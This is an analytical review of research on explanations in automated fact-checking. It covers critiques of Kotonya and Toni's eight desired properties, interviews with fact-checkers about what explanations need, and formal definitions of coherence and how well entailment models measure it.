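Kotonya and Toni say that systems that highlight words by attention or generate language do not satisfy the coherence property "because they are non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This is only partly right. A trained network with fixed weights normally computes the same attention weights each time it receives the same input. Randomness enters mainly during training, or when a language model picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and developers can switch off this random choice.

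Kotonya and Toni also did not apply the rule consistently. Besides the two rule-based systems, they credited their own with coherence, although it writes summaries with a neural network. They did so because they had evaluated its explanations with three measures of coherence that they had defined. This reason is sensible, but it is unrelated to determinism, and it implies that text generation can be coherent.

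Conversely, some systems that were closer to rules received no credit. Kotonya and Toni group the 2017 system of Popat and colleagues with the attention-based neural networks, but it used logistic regression and a related statistical model rather than attention. *XFake* (Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, 2019) showed users 80 decision trees and marked the path taken through each. Such a path is effectively a rule, because it is a series of tests leading to a result.

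Rules do not guarantee a coherent explanation either. *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Ahmadi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the other rule-based system, which finds patterns in a knowledge base, turns them into weighted rules and applies them to a claim. One rule refutes the claim that Elon Musk founded Chevrolet, because he was born in 1971 and the company dates from 1911. This explanation has basic coherence, since nobody can found a company before being born. Another rule supports the claim that William Durant founded Chevrolet, because he was a key person there and had founded another car company. The claim is true, but the argument is weak, because many executives could meet both conditions without having founded the company in question.

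Some of the rules are much worse. To check whether Glen Cook wrote the novel *Cold Copper Tears*, the system used a set of rules that included one under which a person is the author of a work if its running time is a smaller number than the year the person became active. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is invalid. The same set contains a rule with identical conditions and the opposite conclusion, that the person is not the author. The system gives the second rule more weight, but reporting that a rule of this kind was satisfied does not by itself make an explanation coherent.

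A better argument for crediting this system is that Ahmadi and colleagues added a constraint that a claim cannot be both true and false. In its simpler mode, the system checks for contradiction by giving no verdict if its rules support both. This check is weaker in the weighted mode, where, by their account, the system may violate the constraint to find a more likely answer.

Kotonya and Toni's determinism corresponds to stability in Sokol and Flach's fact sheets, a safety requirement that the same input should yield the same explanation. Stability and coherence are independent. A program could print the same self-contradictory paragraph every time, and a language model could produce two differently worded explanations for the same input that are each consistent. Coherence has to be established by checking the text for contradictions, but determinism helps anyone who wants to certify a system,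 because an explanation that has passed the check will stay the same when the input is repeated.

Later definitions of coherence differ. Warren and colleagues restate the eight properties and describe coherent explanations as ones that follow natural laws or are rule-based or otherwise deterministic, which makes Kotonya and Toni's shortcut for scoring part of the definition. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) instead defines a free-text explanation as coherent if no set of its statements is contradictory, regardless of how the text was produced.

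### Interactiveness

Kotonya and Toni contradict themselves about which systems are interactive. In their prose they name XFake and CredEye, and cite a 2018 paper by Popat and others for CredEye. In their table they mark XFake and a 2017 system by Popat and colleagues as interactive, but not the 2018 system. The 2018 paper in their references is about DeClarE, a neural network that highlights words. Popat's doctoral thesis describes CredEye as a web interface built on the 2017 model, so the table is right and the citation in the prose is wrong.

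CredEye and XFake are interactive in different ways. A CredEye user types in a claim and receives a verdict with extracts from articles. The user can then inspect the system's scores for each article and its source, and click a button to agree or disagree with the verdict. XFake users can hover over a highlighted word to see how much it contributed, or expand and collapse the decision trees, but Yang and colleagues describe no way for them to give feedback. XFake therefore does not meet Kotonya and Toni's definition, which requires feedback. It comes closer to meeting Sokol and Flach's, which concerns the reader's control over the explanation. The fact sheets distinguish interaction with feedback from interaction without it, and developers are expected to state in them what effect any feedback has on the model.

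In fact-checking, a button for agreeing or disagreeing records what readers believe. If developers used these votes to adjust verdicts, an organised group could get a false claim marked true. Feedback that includes evidence, such as a document the system missed, is safer because someone can check it.

For a professional fact-checker, the most useful interaction is probably testing a verdict, for example by rewording the claim or removing a doubtful document and seeing whether the verdict changes. Both systems allow part of this. Users can submit a reworded claim, and CredEye also lets them restrict the search to news sites or social media, but they still have to compare the results themselves and work out what made the difference.

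An interactive display can also make a poor analysis look informative. One of XFake's three components classifies statements by features such as the proportion of nouns and adjectives, and a chart shows users how each feature affected the result. This component was right only 53.2% of the time on statements divided about evenly between true and false, so a user could explore the chart and learn almost nothing about whether a statement was true.

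### Parsimony

Kotonya and Toni define a parsimonious explanation as one that contains all the information needed and little else, but their scoring covers only the second requirement. They count rules, highlighted words and word clouds as parsimonious, and also credit a summarising system whose developers evaluated its output for redundancy.

Highlighted words are brief. In the examples in Popat's thesis, DeClarE highlights phrases such as "barely true" and "sketchy evidence" in articles about a claim. From these phrases, a reader can learn that some writer doubted the claim, but not why. Finding out means reading the surrounding article, which is much longer than a written explanation would be. The credit is also inconsistent, since XFake highlights words too but receives none, possibly because it adds charts, similar examples and the 80 trees.

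A preference for brevity can lead to uninformative explanations. Gad-Elrab and colleagues made conciseness a design goal and measured it by the number of facts in an explanation. They note that, by this measure, if a text states outright that George Lucas influenced Christopher Nolan, the most concise explanation of that claim is the claim itself. A fact-checker would learn only that someone else had made the same statement.

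Their experiment suggests that readers need more facts. They showed crowd workers a statement with an explanation and asked whether the statement was correct. Explanations with more facts were easier to understand, contrary to what the design goal assumed. Participants took 27 seconds on average to reach a judgement with an explanation, compared with 51 seconds with ordinary search results. However, every statement in the experiment was true, so the results don't show how well such explanations help people recognise a false one.

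Length can still be a drawback. Yang and colleagues tested XFake with 147 people and found that its explanations helped them predict what the system would do, but took time to read. A better test of parsimony than length is to remove a sentence and see whether a reader can still tell why the verdict follows. For the windmill claim, the explanation must distinguish good sites from poor ones, and someone who only wants to know whether to share the meme needs little more. A fact-checker preparing an article would also want a second source, so whether a sentence is redundant depends on the reader.

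### How much agreement lies behind the list

Researchers have not agreed on the desired properties, although Eldifrawi and colleagues write that they have and cite the 2019 list as support. In that paper, Sokol and Flach say only that a consensus "is still emerging", and a year later they wrote that one had yet to emerge. For example, researchers who work on fact-checking use "coherence" to mean agreement with the reader's beliefs, satisfaction of rules, determinism, consistency with the verdict or freedom from contradiction, so two developers could each report that their explanations were coherent without having tested the same thing.

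Warren and colleagues accept that the eight properties are useful to researchers building explanation methods, but raise the more basic objection that the list reflects what developers intuitively find satisfactory rather than what users need. The objection is a little harsh, because Sokol and Flach drew on research into how people explain things to each other, and the properties of timing and impartiality come from journalism. But Kotonya and Toni derived their list from the literature and did not ask working fact-checkers which properties would help them or what was missing.

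## What fact-checkers need an explanation to contain

Kotonya and Toni were typical of their field in not asking fact-checkers. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examined the introductions of 100 highly cited papers to find out who was supposed to use each system, how, and for what purpose. Many papers proposed several uses. The papers mentioned who would act on the output for only 6.25% of the proposed uses that involved generating a justification. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers altogether, 81% relied on classifying claims and only 31% included a search for evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is most of what fact-checkers do.

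Research aims have since moved closer to fact-checkers' work. *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to repeat the analysis on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. The share aiming to generate justifications rose from 9.0% to 21.6%, and the share aiming to replace fact-checkers fell from 24.0% to 3.9%. However, more papers than before proposed to debunk claims without specifying whether the system would assist fact-checkers or replace them. The comparison is rough, because people labelled the earlier papers and the model labelled the later ones. In a test, the model's labels for a paper's purpose overlapped with human labels by only about 35%.

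### The interviews

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers in June and July 2024 about what they need an explanation to contain. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and an international conference, and received 31 genuine responses and more than 200 spurious ones. Three of the interviewees worked in Poland, one in both Ireland and the United States, and one each in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India. The interviewees had two to twelve years' experience.

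Each interview took about an hour by video call. Participants described a claim they had checked recently, how they chose the evidence and reached a verdict, and how they would explain it. They then imagined an AI assistant for one step of their work and said what information they would want from it. The analysis drew on grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the data instead of starting with a fixed list. The first author labelled the transcripts line by line, and all three authors grouped the labels into themes, finding no new ones after the eighth interview.

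Nine participants raised replicability, nine raised verifiability and nine wanted the system to explain its process. Eight wanted it to explain uncertainty, and three raised faithfulness. These figures show how many people mentioned a theme, not how much it mattered to them, and the interview questions probably influenced the counts. The interview guide included questions about what transparency means in fact-checking and how participants achieve it, which encourage answers about showing sources. The interviewers also added questions about confidence scores after noticing that participants paid attention to the scores.

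The figure for faithfulness is particularly hard to interpret. The study's text describes the views of four people, not three. Three would accept an easily understood explanation even if it did not reflect how the tool worked, while the fourth worried that the tool might invent its method.

Ten people cannot represent a profession that had 439 active projects in 111 countries in May 2024. The participants were volunteers, and the interviews were all in English, which may have kept some fact-checkers away. More importantly, participants described their own habits and imagined a tool, but nobody watched them use one, so the study doesn't show whether a fact-checker on a deadline would read the details they asked for. Their complaints about chatbots date from mid-2024 and may be outdated, but what they wanted to check depends much less on the state of the technology.

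Two larger studies support this picture only in general terms. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (Wolfe and Mitra, 2024) reports concerns, including a lack of transparency, from 38 people at 29 organisations on six continents. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) thought that software for drafting notes on social media posts could support professionals but not replace them. Both studies mainly covered the uses of AI, so the list of what an explanation should contain still rests largely on the ten interviews.

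### The why, the how and the who

Warren and colleagues group what participants wanted to know about a verdict into three categories: why the system reached it, how it reached it, and who made the system.

To show why a claim received its verdict, an explanation needs to identify the specific evidence behind it. Eight participants said an explanation must give its sources, and they wanted it to point to the exact passage, image region or moment in a recording. An American journalist said she would click through to every source to check that the AI had reported it accurately. A Polish fact-checker wanted timestamps for the suspicious moments in a video, partly because she could then show readers the same clip.

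Fact-checkers have good reason to check citations. In a 2019 trial that Warren and colleagues cite, journalists judged that only 58% of the evidence sentences one tool retrieved were relevant to the claim. Language models added the problem of invented source details. In interviews with fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine for *From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025), a German broadcaster's research team reported that chatbots frequently made up details such as page numbers. An invented page number may be worse than none because it makes the citation look checkable.

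Participants also wanted to know the reasons for any doubt about the verdict, such as a key report whose author has had papers retracted. A percentage without such reasons meant little to several of them.

Fact-checkers need to know how the system found its evidence: which sources it searched, which search terms it used, and why it selected some documents over others. The American journalist gave the example of an explanation that a tool had searched all of someone's tweets from the past 12 months and then narrowed them down by keyword. She contrasted this with a real tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not follow despite being fairly technical for a journalist. Participants wanted the process explained in terms of their own work, although a language model does not check a claim the way a person does.

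The search history is relatively easy to report accurately, because the program that runs the searches can record each query and each page it opens, so the explanation doesn't have to rely on the model's account. The reasons for choosing one document over another are harder to report accurately, because the model usually has to generate them itself.

The "who" of an explanation covers the training data and who made the system. Seven participants considered this information essential for knowing when to rely on a system. They wanted to know the training data's source, size and languages, and a Ukrainian journalist also asked about the founders and their finances. The interest in languages was practical; a Nigerian journalist, for example, found that tools failed to understand his accent even when he spoke English.

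The answers to these questions are the same for every claim, so they don't need to appear in every explanation and could go on a permanent page linked from each verdict. They resemble the operational requirements on Sokol and Flach's fact sheets.

How much explanation participants wanted also depended on the task. Most had little interest in how claim-detection tools worked, since a poor suggestion does little harm and other tools may catch claims that one misses. The Nigerian journalist had worked out from experience that one tool picked sentences with figures or superlatives such as "highest". Participants wanted much more detail about verdicts, which they would have to answer for.

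### Replicability and verifiability

An explanation is verifiable if a reader can check that the evidence exists, matches the explanation's description of it and supports the verdict. It is replicable if the reader can also retrace how the checker found and used that evidence. A quotation with a page number may be verifiable but not replicable, because the reader cannot tell how the checker chose that book or what else the search found.

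Participants applied both standards to their own articles. One compared fact-checking to a mathematics class where pupils must show their work. Another said his organisation spells out every step for readers, including which website to open and which page of a document to find. Three participants said free or open tools let readers repeat a check, and one of them avoided paid recognition tools for this reason.

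That standard is hard to meet for a system built on a commercial language model. A reader without access to the model cannot rerun it, and even a reader with access may get a different answer. Readers can still repeat the search and read the sources. Since search results and web pages change, the explanation would need to give the date of the search and link to saved copies.

Participants acknowledged that their published fact-checks leave out some of the research, which one of them called chaotic, and present a straight path to the conclusion. Replicability in this sense means that a reader can follow one sound route to the verdict. But tidying up the research may remove evidence against the verdict. Software can easily avoid this by giving the straight path in the explanation and linking to the full search record.

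### Primary sources

These fact-checkers looked for evidence in primary sources: court documents, official statements, datasets, original recordings, or the person who first made the claim. The Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because the media add their own interpretation. A Polish director preferred data to be as raw as possible. He also checked whether a dataset covered the right period, whether anyone had criticised its methods and whether someone had altered it.

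Automated systems mostly use secondary sources, such as Wikipedia, news reports and existing fact-checks. These are easier to search and process than scanned records, tables and video. Systems also tend to assess separately whether each document supports the claim, whereas fact-checkers compare sources.

Treating documents separately can make weak evidence look strong. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that a system may retrieve many documents that all derive from one source, and that the number of documents may then sway users. The windmill experiment had this problem on a small scale, since both pieces of evidence came from fact-checks of the same meme.

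However, a primary source is not necessarily reliable. A minister's speech is the best evidence of what the minister said but may be poor evidence that it is true, and official statistics may themselves be in dispute. Preferring primary sources is therefore most useful when an explanation also specifies what each source is evidence for.

Sometimes no document settles the question. The Ukrainian journalist described asking environmental experts whether a figure was realistic. A system that cannot consult experts should at least identify the missing information, so the fact-checker knows whom to ask.

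### Different contents for different verdicts

Six participants said the verdict affects what they write. Clearly true or false claims are the easiest to explain, while partly true ones need more context and space.

| Verdict | What the explanation should contain |
|---|---|
| True | The evidence that confirms the claim |
| False | Why the claim is false, where the false information came from, and why the correct information is true |
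| Half-true or misleading | Which part is true, what is missing, and why the true part does not prove what it seems to |
| Unverifiable | All the available evidence and what it leaves open |

Three participants had abandoned some unverifiable claims for lack of information, but others thought fact-checks of such claims were worth publishing. One argued that readers benefit from learning that a popular belief has no good data behind it. If fact-checkers often drop these claims, their archives contain few examples to teach a model to explain why a claim is unverifiable.

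The labels in many datasets make it harder to vary an explanation's contents in this way. Researchers often simplify fact-checkers' ratings by merging "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" into "not enough information". A claim that is half true on good evidence then gets the same label as one that nobody can check. The explanation for the first needs to identify the true and false parts, while the explanation for the second needs to say what evidence is missing. Researchers also often exclude organisations that give no fixed ratings, so their datasets lack the written conclusions that organisations such as Full Fact use to handle mixed cases.

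The Polish director hoped that readers would remember a written verdict rather than a label, but he pointed out that a sentence leaves more room for loaded wording.

### How these needs compare with the eight properties

Warren and colleagues find limited support for five of Kotonya and Toni's eight properties: coherence, causality, context-fullness, impartiality and parsimony. The support is weaker than the shared names suggest. Warren and colleagues take causality to mean that an explanation follows logical reasoning, whereas Kotonya and Toni require a causal model of how inputs lead to the verdict, which none of the quoted participants asked for. The evidence for parsimony is that participants wanted specific explanations they could check easily, which is not quite the same as wanting short ones.

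Impartiality has clearer support, because participants worried about bias in AI tools as well as in their own work. One Polish organisation requires everyone on the team to agree before it publishes an article, to reduce the influence of any one person's views.

Warren and colleagues do not claim support for actionability, interactiveness or chronology, but their interviews contain limited evidence for chronology and actionability. Checking that a dataset covers the right period is a matter of timing, and a page reference gives the reader something to act on.

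The eight properties do not include replicability, verifiability, or an account of uncertainty and missing information. An explanation that corrects a claim briefly and in neutral language without linking to any sources would do well on several of the eight, but a fact-checker would have to start the research again.

Replicability can therefore matter more than brevity. Leaving out the sources and search terms saves a minute of reading, but a fact-checker may then have to spend an hour searching. Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should not cut such details to shorten an explanation. This conclusion counts against how Kotonya and Toni scored parsimony, but not against their definition of it.

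An explanation can have too much detail, though. Four participants feared that accounts of how an AI system works would be too complex or take too long to understand. Details are worth including if a fact-checker can use them to check something. One participant's organisation begins each article with a short list of arguments that must lead logically to the verdict. An automated explanation could use the same layout, with the argument first and the search details below it.

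### What the windmill explanation would contain

For the windmill claim, an explanation that met these needs might contain:

1. A verdict in a sentence: the claim is misleading, because it may hold for windmills at poor sites but not for those at good ones.
2. Hughes's original passage, with the book and page, including the sentences about sites that the meme left out.
3. The 2010 analysis of fifty studies itself, with the page that gives the average energy return and a note on which turbines it covers.
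4. The search terms, the places searched and the date, with the reason for using the two fact-checks only as leads to the original sources.
5. Anything the search could not establish, such as how many turbines stand at sites too poor to repay their energy.
6. A link to information about the system's makers, training data and languages.

The verdict explanation in the experiment had little of this. It did not quote Hughes's own text or report any search. It also did not name its sources, so participants could not judge them.

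### Readers, developers, moderators and speakers

The fact-checkers interviewed distinguished between what they need from a tool and what they write for the public. They said that they cannot predict what readers already know, so they assume very little knowledge and supply the background. A reader of the windmill check needs the argument and a way to reach the sources, but probably not the details of the training data. The interviews are indirect evidence of what readers need, since they record what professionals believe about readers.

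Developers need explanations that help them find faults. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) reports earlier research in which engineers used explainability tools mainly for debugging and developing models. Developers may want technical detail that a journalist would struggle to follow. If a verdict is wrong, they need to know whether the search missed the right document or the model misinterpreted it, because each fault requires a different fix.

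Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules and what to do about it. An explanation of why a claim is false covers only part of that decision, because many false statements break no rule. Little is known about what else moderators would want from an explanation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that none of the 100 papers they studied named human moderators as intended users, although 4% proposed automated moderation.

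The person whose post a platform removes or demotes has a different interest again, which is to contest the decision. In the European Union this person has a legal right to reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which include social networks. When a service restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must normally send that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover:

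- the restriction imposed, such as removal or demotion
- the facts on which the service relied
- any use of automated means in the decision
- the law or term in question, and why the content breaks it
- the ways to challenge the decision

Article 17 requires a platform to give users a statement when it restricts their posts. If a platform demotes the windmill meme for breaking its rules on misinformation, the statement must identify the rule and explain how the post breaks it. Even an excellent explanation of turbine energy would not be enough on its own. A news organisation that publishes a fact-check of the meme owes its creator no statement under Article 17.

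In other respects, the law requires less than the fact-checkers asked for. Article 17 requires a platform to disclose its use of automation but does not mention search terms or training data. It also does not require the platform to let the user retrace the check. Someone who posted the windmill meme could therefore learn which rule it broke and how to appeal without learning where the system looked for evidence.

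## Coherence between claim, verdict and explanation

Researchers call an explanation coherent when its sentences do not contradict each other and fit the claim and the verdict. Some explanations fail this requirement, and the failure can be detected without opening a source. This sense of "coherence" is purely logical, unlike those in Sokol and Flach's list and Kotonya and Toni's audit. Software can in principle test for it because it concerns relations between texts.

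### The PUBHEALTH study

Kotonya and Toni (2020) gave the first formal definitions of coherence for fact-checking in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*. They built PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 health claims, each with a verdict and a journalist's text as its explanation. The claims came from five fact-checking sites, a site that reviews health journalism, and the news agencies Associated Press and Reuters. They reduced the 141 ratings to four labels: true, false, mixture and unproven.

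About a third of the claims in Kotonya and Toni's dataset are news agency headlines, which nobody had fact-checked. They assumed that these headlines were true and used the opening paragraph of each story as the explanation. Such a paragraph repeats the headline in more detail but gives no argument that it is true.

They then trained two separate models. One selects the five sentences of an article most similar to the claim and predicts a verdict from them. The best version was right about 70% of the time. The other condenses the article into a short explanation. It does not receive the predicted verdict, so nothing ensures that the explanation agrees with the verdict.

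Some of the explanations made little sense. One false claim was that, under Obamacare, Medicare covers patients aged 76 and over only if their primary care physician admits them to hospital. The version of the model trained on health claims produced an explanation that included the sentence "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage." Researchers usually score a summary by counting the words it shares with a reference text, but this is a poor measure of whether the summary makes sense, so Kotonya and Toni defined three properties to test as well.

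### Three definitions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not". For a claim C and an explanation E made up of the sentences e₁ to e_N, the definitions are:

- **Strong global coherence:** for every eᵢ in E, eᵢ ⊨ C. Every sentence implies that the claim is true.
- **Weak global coherence:** for every eᵢ in E, eᵢ ⊭ ¬C. No sentence implies that the claim is false, though sentences may be neutral.
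- **Local coherence:** for every eᵢ and eⱼ in E, eᵢ ⊭ ¬eⱼ. No sentence contradicts another.

An explanation can have strong global coherence without local coherence. "The turbine repaid its energy in exactly six months" and "The turbine repaid its energy in exactly nine months" both imply that it did so within a year, but they cannot both be true.

Kotonya and Toni describe global coherence as fit with both the claim and its label, but none of their formulas include the label. The omission makes no difference in their example of an explanation with all three properties, because the claim is true and an explanation that fits it also fits the label. The claim is that a list of chemicals accurately depicts the composition of a banana, and the one-sentence explanation restates this.

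### The windmill explanation, sentence by sentence

The verdict explanation of the windmill claim makes three points in support of "false". Their relation to the claim depends on how one reads it:

| Point in the explanation | Claim read as "a windmill could fail to repay its energy" | Claim read as "windmills never repay their energy" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim comes from a misrepresented quotation that lacks context | Neutral | Neutral |
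| A well-placed windmill can repay its energy in three years or less | Neutral | Contradicts the claim |
| Turbines produce more energy than was invested in them | Contradicts the claim if it means every turbine | Contradicts the claim |

The explanation has local coherence because its three points are compatible with each other. It lacks strong global coherence on either reading because none of the points implies the claim. It lacks weak global coherence on the second reading, and also on the first reading if the last point covers every turbine.

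The explanation has faults, but it should contradict the claim, because its purpose is to show that the claim is false. Suppose a system instead returned "false" with the explanation "Windmills never repay the energy used to build them. Every turbine runs at a loss until it falls apart." This text supports the claim and contradicts the verdict, yet it satisfies all three definitions.

### False claims

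Kotonya and Toni dealt with this problem by changing the scoring but not the definitions. If an explanation contradicts a claim labelled false, they count the relation as neutral. Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) reused the measures in *Tell Me Why*. In their example, the claim is that four children died immediately after a coronavirus vaccine, and the explanation says that this is false. The explanation contradicts the claim, but they score the relation as neutral.

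With this change, every explanation of a false claim passes the test of weak global coherence, so the test cannot distinguish coherent explanations from incoherent ones for the 30% of PUBHEALTH claims labelled false. Sentences that contradict the claim now count as neutral, and both neutral and supporting sentences pass. Kotonya and Toni chose not to penalise explanations that support a false claim because they could not verify that the support was related to the verdict.

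Strong global coherence is worse, because even a neutral sentence fails it. A text that endorses a false claim can pass, but a refutation never can. For example, Zarharan and colleagues gave a fine-tuned version of Vicuna, a small open language model, the claim that a government shutdown had led the Obama administration to shut down the Amber Alert programme, which broadcasts news of abducted children. They also gave it the correct verdict, "false". The model's explanation only repeated the claim, so it had perfect strong global coherence.

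The change also doesn't help with claims labelled "mixture". One such claim in PUBHEALTH is that expired pancake mix is dangerously toxic. The journalist explains that mouldy mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but that mix past its date is not inherently dangerous to ordinarily healthy people. The second part contradicts the claim, so this good explanation fails even the weak test.

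### Comparing sentences with the verdict

One repair is to compare each sentence with the verdict instead of the claim. Let V be the verdict written as a proposition about the claim: C if the verdict is "true", ¬C if it is "false", and "C is partly true and partly false" if it is "mixture". Strong coherence would then require eᵢ ⊨ V for every sentence, and weak coherence would require eᵢ ⊭ ¬V. Kotonya and Toni's study and the two 2024 studies that reused its measures all contain something similar, though none defines coherence this way. Kotonya and Toni asked annotators which verdict they would give after reading the whole explanation, as did Zarharan and colleagues. *RU22Fact* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training method that rewards a model for explanations from which a classifier can recover the correct verdict.

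In its weak form, the repair works for the windmill claim. If the claim is about windmills in general, the second and third points support "false" and the first is neutral, so the explanation passes. The system's imaginary defence of the claim now fails, as it should. The repaired test also reveals a problem that the original did not. If the claim is only about what a windmill *could* do, the second point no longer supports the verdict.

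The strong form is still too strict. The point about the misleading quotation neither proves nor disproves anything about turbines, but deleting it would remove context that readers of the meme lacked. PolitiFact's ruling on Donald Trump's claim that noise from windmills causes cancer raises a similar difficulty. The ruling has four sentences: Trump made the claim, the White House provided no evidence, no study supports the claim, and the rating is Pants on Fire. Only the last implies that the claim is false, and it does so by stating the verdict.

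If the sentences instead had to support the verdict jointly, "This claim is false" would count as a complete explanation. Llama-70B came close to this in Zarharan and colleagues' study when it explained the Amber Alert verdict by saying only that the programme had not been shut down. A better test would exclude sentences that merely restate the verdict, then check that the rest jointly support it and that none contradicts it.

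PolitiFact's ruling fails this test. Without the rating, its sentences show that the claim is unsupported, not that it is false. To get from one to the other, a reader needs PolitiFact's principle that the burden of proof lies with the speaker, so the explanation would have to state that principle for readers who don't know it.

### Entailment models compared with people

Checking thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so researchers use entailment models, which classify whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Kotonya and Toni ran three such models on their whole test set of 1,183 claims and asked five people to judge the explanations of 25 claims. Zeng and colleagues repeated the evaluation with *RU22Fact*, a dataset of 16,033 claims about the war in Ukraine, using two models, BERT and RoBERTa, and five annotators who judged 100 samples. The table gives the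 percentage of explanations that passed each test.

| Explanations | Judge | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH, by journalists | People | 76.8 | 98.4 | 65.6 |
| | Three entailment models | 1.3–8.7 | 75.9–87.6 | 52.1–55.2 |
| PUBHEALTH, by the health-trained model | People | 60.4 | 76.8 | 59.3 |
| | Three entailment models | 0.6–7.6 | 76.2–89.7 | 60.1–64.6 |
| *RU22Fact*, reference texts | People | 58.2 | 96.6 | 93.4 |
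| | RoBERTa | 24.1 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| | BERT | 37.7 | 60.2 | 60.4 |

Both studies concluded that entailment models approximate human judgement well for weak global coherence and local coherence, but poorly for strong global coherence. The conclusion about strong global coherence is sound, but the studies overstate how well the models approximate human judgement for the other two properties.

The comparisons are between averages, and two judges can each pass 60% of explanations without passing the same ones. In *RU22Fact*, people passed more than 90% of the explanations on both tests where RoBERTa did well, so a program that passed every explanation would have come within ten points of people's pass rate. In the PUBHEALTH study, the entailment models did not even rank the sources of explanations as people did. People found local coherence most often in the journalists' texts, while all three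 entailment models found it most often in the texts generated by the health-trained model.

Kotonya and Toni's annotators read the whole explanation and chose a verdict, while the models compared each sentence with the claim separately. This difference probably explains much of the gap between people and models in strong global coherence, since an explanation can support a verdict as a whole even if few of its sentences do so alone.

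The annotators also did not agree much with each other. On yes-or-no questions about the journalists' explanations, such as whether any sentences contradicted each other, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For explanations by the model trained on other topics, it was 0.06. Kotonya and Toni said that a larger human study would be needed to verify their results.

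### Correlations in "Tell Me Why"

Zarharan and colleagues made the more demanding comparison, between coherence scores and human ratings of the same explanations. They tested seven language models, including GPT-4, on PUBHEALTH. They rebuilt the coherence measures from the published description because Kotonya and Toni had not released the code. Five annotators spent about 250 hours rating 520 explanations on seven criteria.

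None of the three coherence measures correlated above 0.223 with any human rating. Local coherence should have matched the annotators' ratings of internal consistency, since both concern contradictions within the text. Their correlation was −0.004 when the models received the verdict and −0.027 when they had to predict it. Annotators found few contradictions in any of the explanations, which makes a high correlation hard to obtain even for a good measure. But the entailment model also produced many false positives. It found contradictions in about a quarter of the explanations by a fine-tuned Vicuna that predicted its own verdicts, whereas annotators found practically none in the 52 they read.

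Strong global coherence was a misleading guide to quality. Among models that received the verdict, the fine-tuned Vicuna scored highest on this measure, at 30.5%, and GPT-4 without worked examples scored 1.4%. Annotators also checked whether each explanation led them to the correct verdict, included the important information and added nothing from outside the source. GPT-4's explanations met all three conditions in 77% of cases and Vicuna's in 37%.

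The journalists' own texts met these conditions only 25% of the time, mostly because they included information that was not in the accompanying article. A fact-checker would hardly consider it a fault to use other sources. The PUBHEALTH collection process also introduced errors. For example, the text collected as the explanation for one claim about a brain supplement is a news paragraph about Australian bushfires.

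### Measurements since 2024

These results come from entailment models released by 2020 and language models released by 2023. No later study appears to have compared the three coherence measures with human ratings, but newer work on related tasks suggests which problems remain.

Entailment judgements have improved. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), a mid-sized language model agreed with the consensus of two annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.75 and 0.76 on a chance-corrected scale). *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) used a language model to judge explanations of how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. The model rejected almost all of the explanations that the researchers had designed to look relevant but explain nothing. A similar model might also catch empty explanations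 of verdicts.

Comparing isolated sentences remains a weakness of entailment measures. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) found that scores were more stable when a language model compared each statement with a full reference explanation than when an entailment model compared pairs of statements. Entailment measures also miss some kinds of error. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested them on summaries of clinical trials written by recent language models. The best entailment measure had a correlation of only 0.30 with overall human ratings of 51 summaries, and entailment scores were least informative about unsupported claims.

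People disagree about whether explanations are consistent, and better models cannot remove that disagreement. Sun found average pairwise agreement of only 0.33 and 0.44 when annotators rated whether explanations in two general datasets were free of contradiction. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) also reports moderate to low agreement among people who ranked fact-checking explanations on criteria that included consistency. A single human rating is therefore a poor standard for evaluating any automatic measure.

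*Co-FactChecker* (2026) scores explanations by their similarity to an expert's text and uses a language model to judge their correctness and comprehensibility. The paper applies an entailment score only to the model's reasoning, which it compares with the full fact-checking article.

### The 2024 framework

Kotonya and Toni returned to the subject in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, which contains definitions and proposed metrics but no experiments. The paper sorts explanations into three forms, each more structured than the last.

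The coherence test for a free-form explanation applies to any number of its statements taken together, so it is stricter than the 2020 requirement that no two sentences conflict. For example, an explanation might contain three statements: a turbine took 1,000 units of energy to build, it generates 500 units a year, and it ran for three years without generating as much energy as it took to build. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

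The proposed coherence metric instead measures the share of sets of statements from the explanation that contradict neither the verdict nor the input. Checking against the verdict resembles the repair above, but the input normally includes the claim, so an explanation that refutes a false claim would again score lower. The number of sets to check also grows quickly with the length of the explanation, and ten sentences already produce more than a thousand.

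A deductive explanation adds links between statements. It can have four further properties:

- It is non-circular if no chain of links leads from a statement back to itself.
- It is strongly relevant if every statement links directly to the verdict.
- It is weakly relevant if every statement reaches the verdict through some chain.
- It is non-redundant if removing any statement would leave the verdict unexplained.

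The paper's example explanation supports the claim that a daffodil can live for more than two years. It states first that daffodils are perennials, second that perennials live for at least two years, and third the claim itself. Each statement links to the next, so the explanation is non-circular and weakly relevant. It is not strongly relevant, because the first statement is linked to the claim only through the second.

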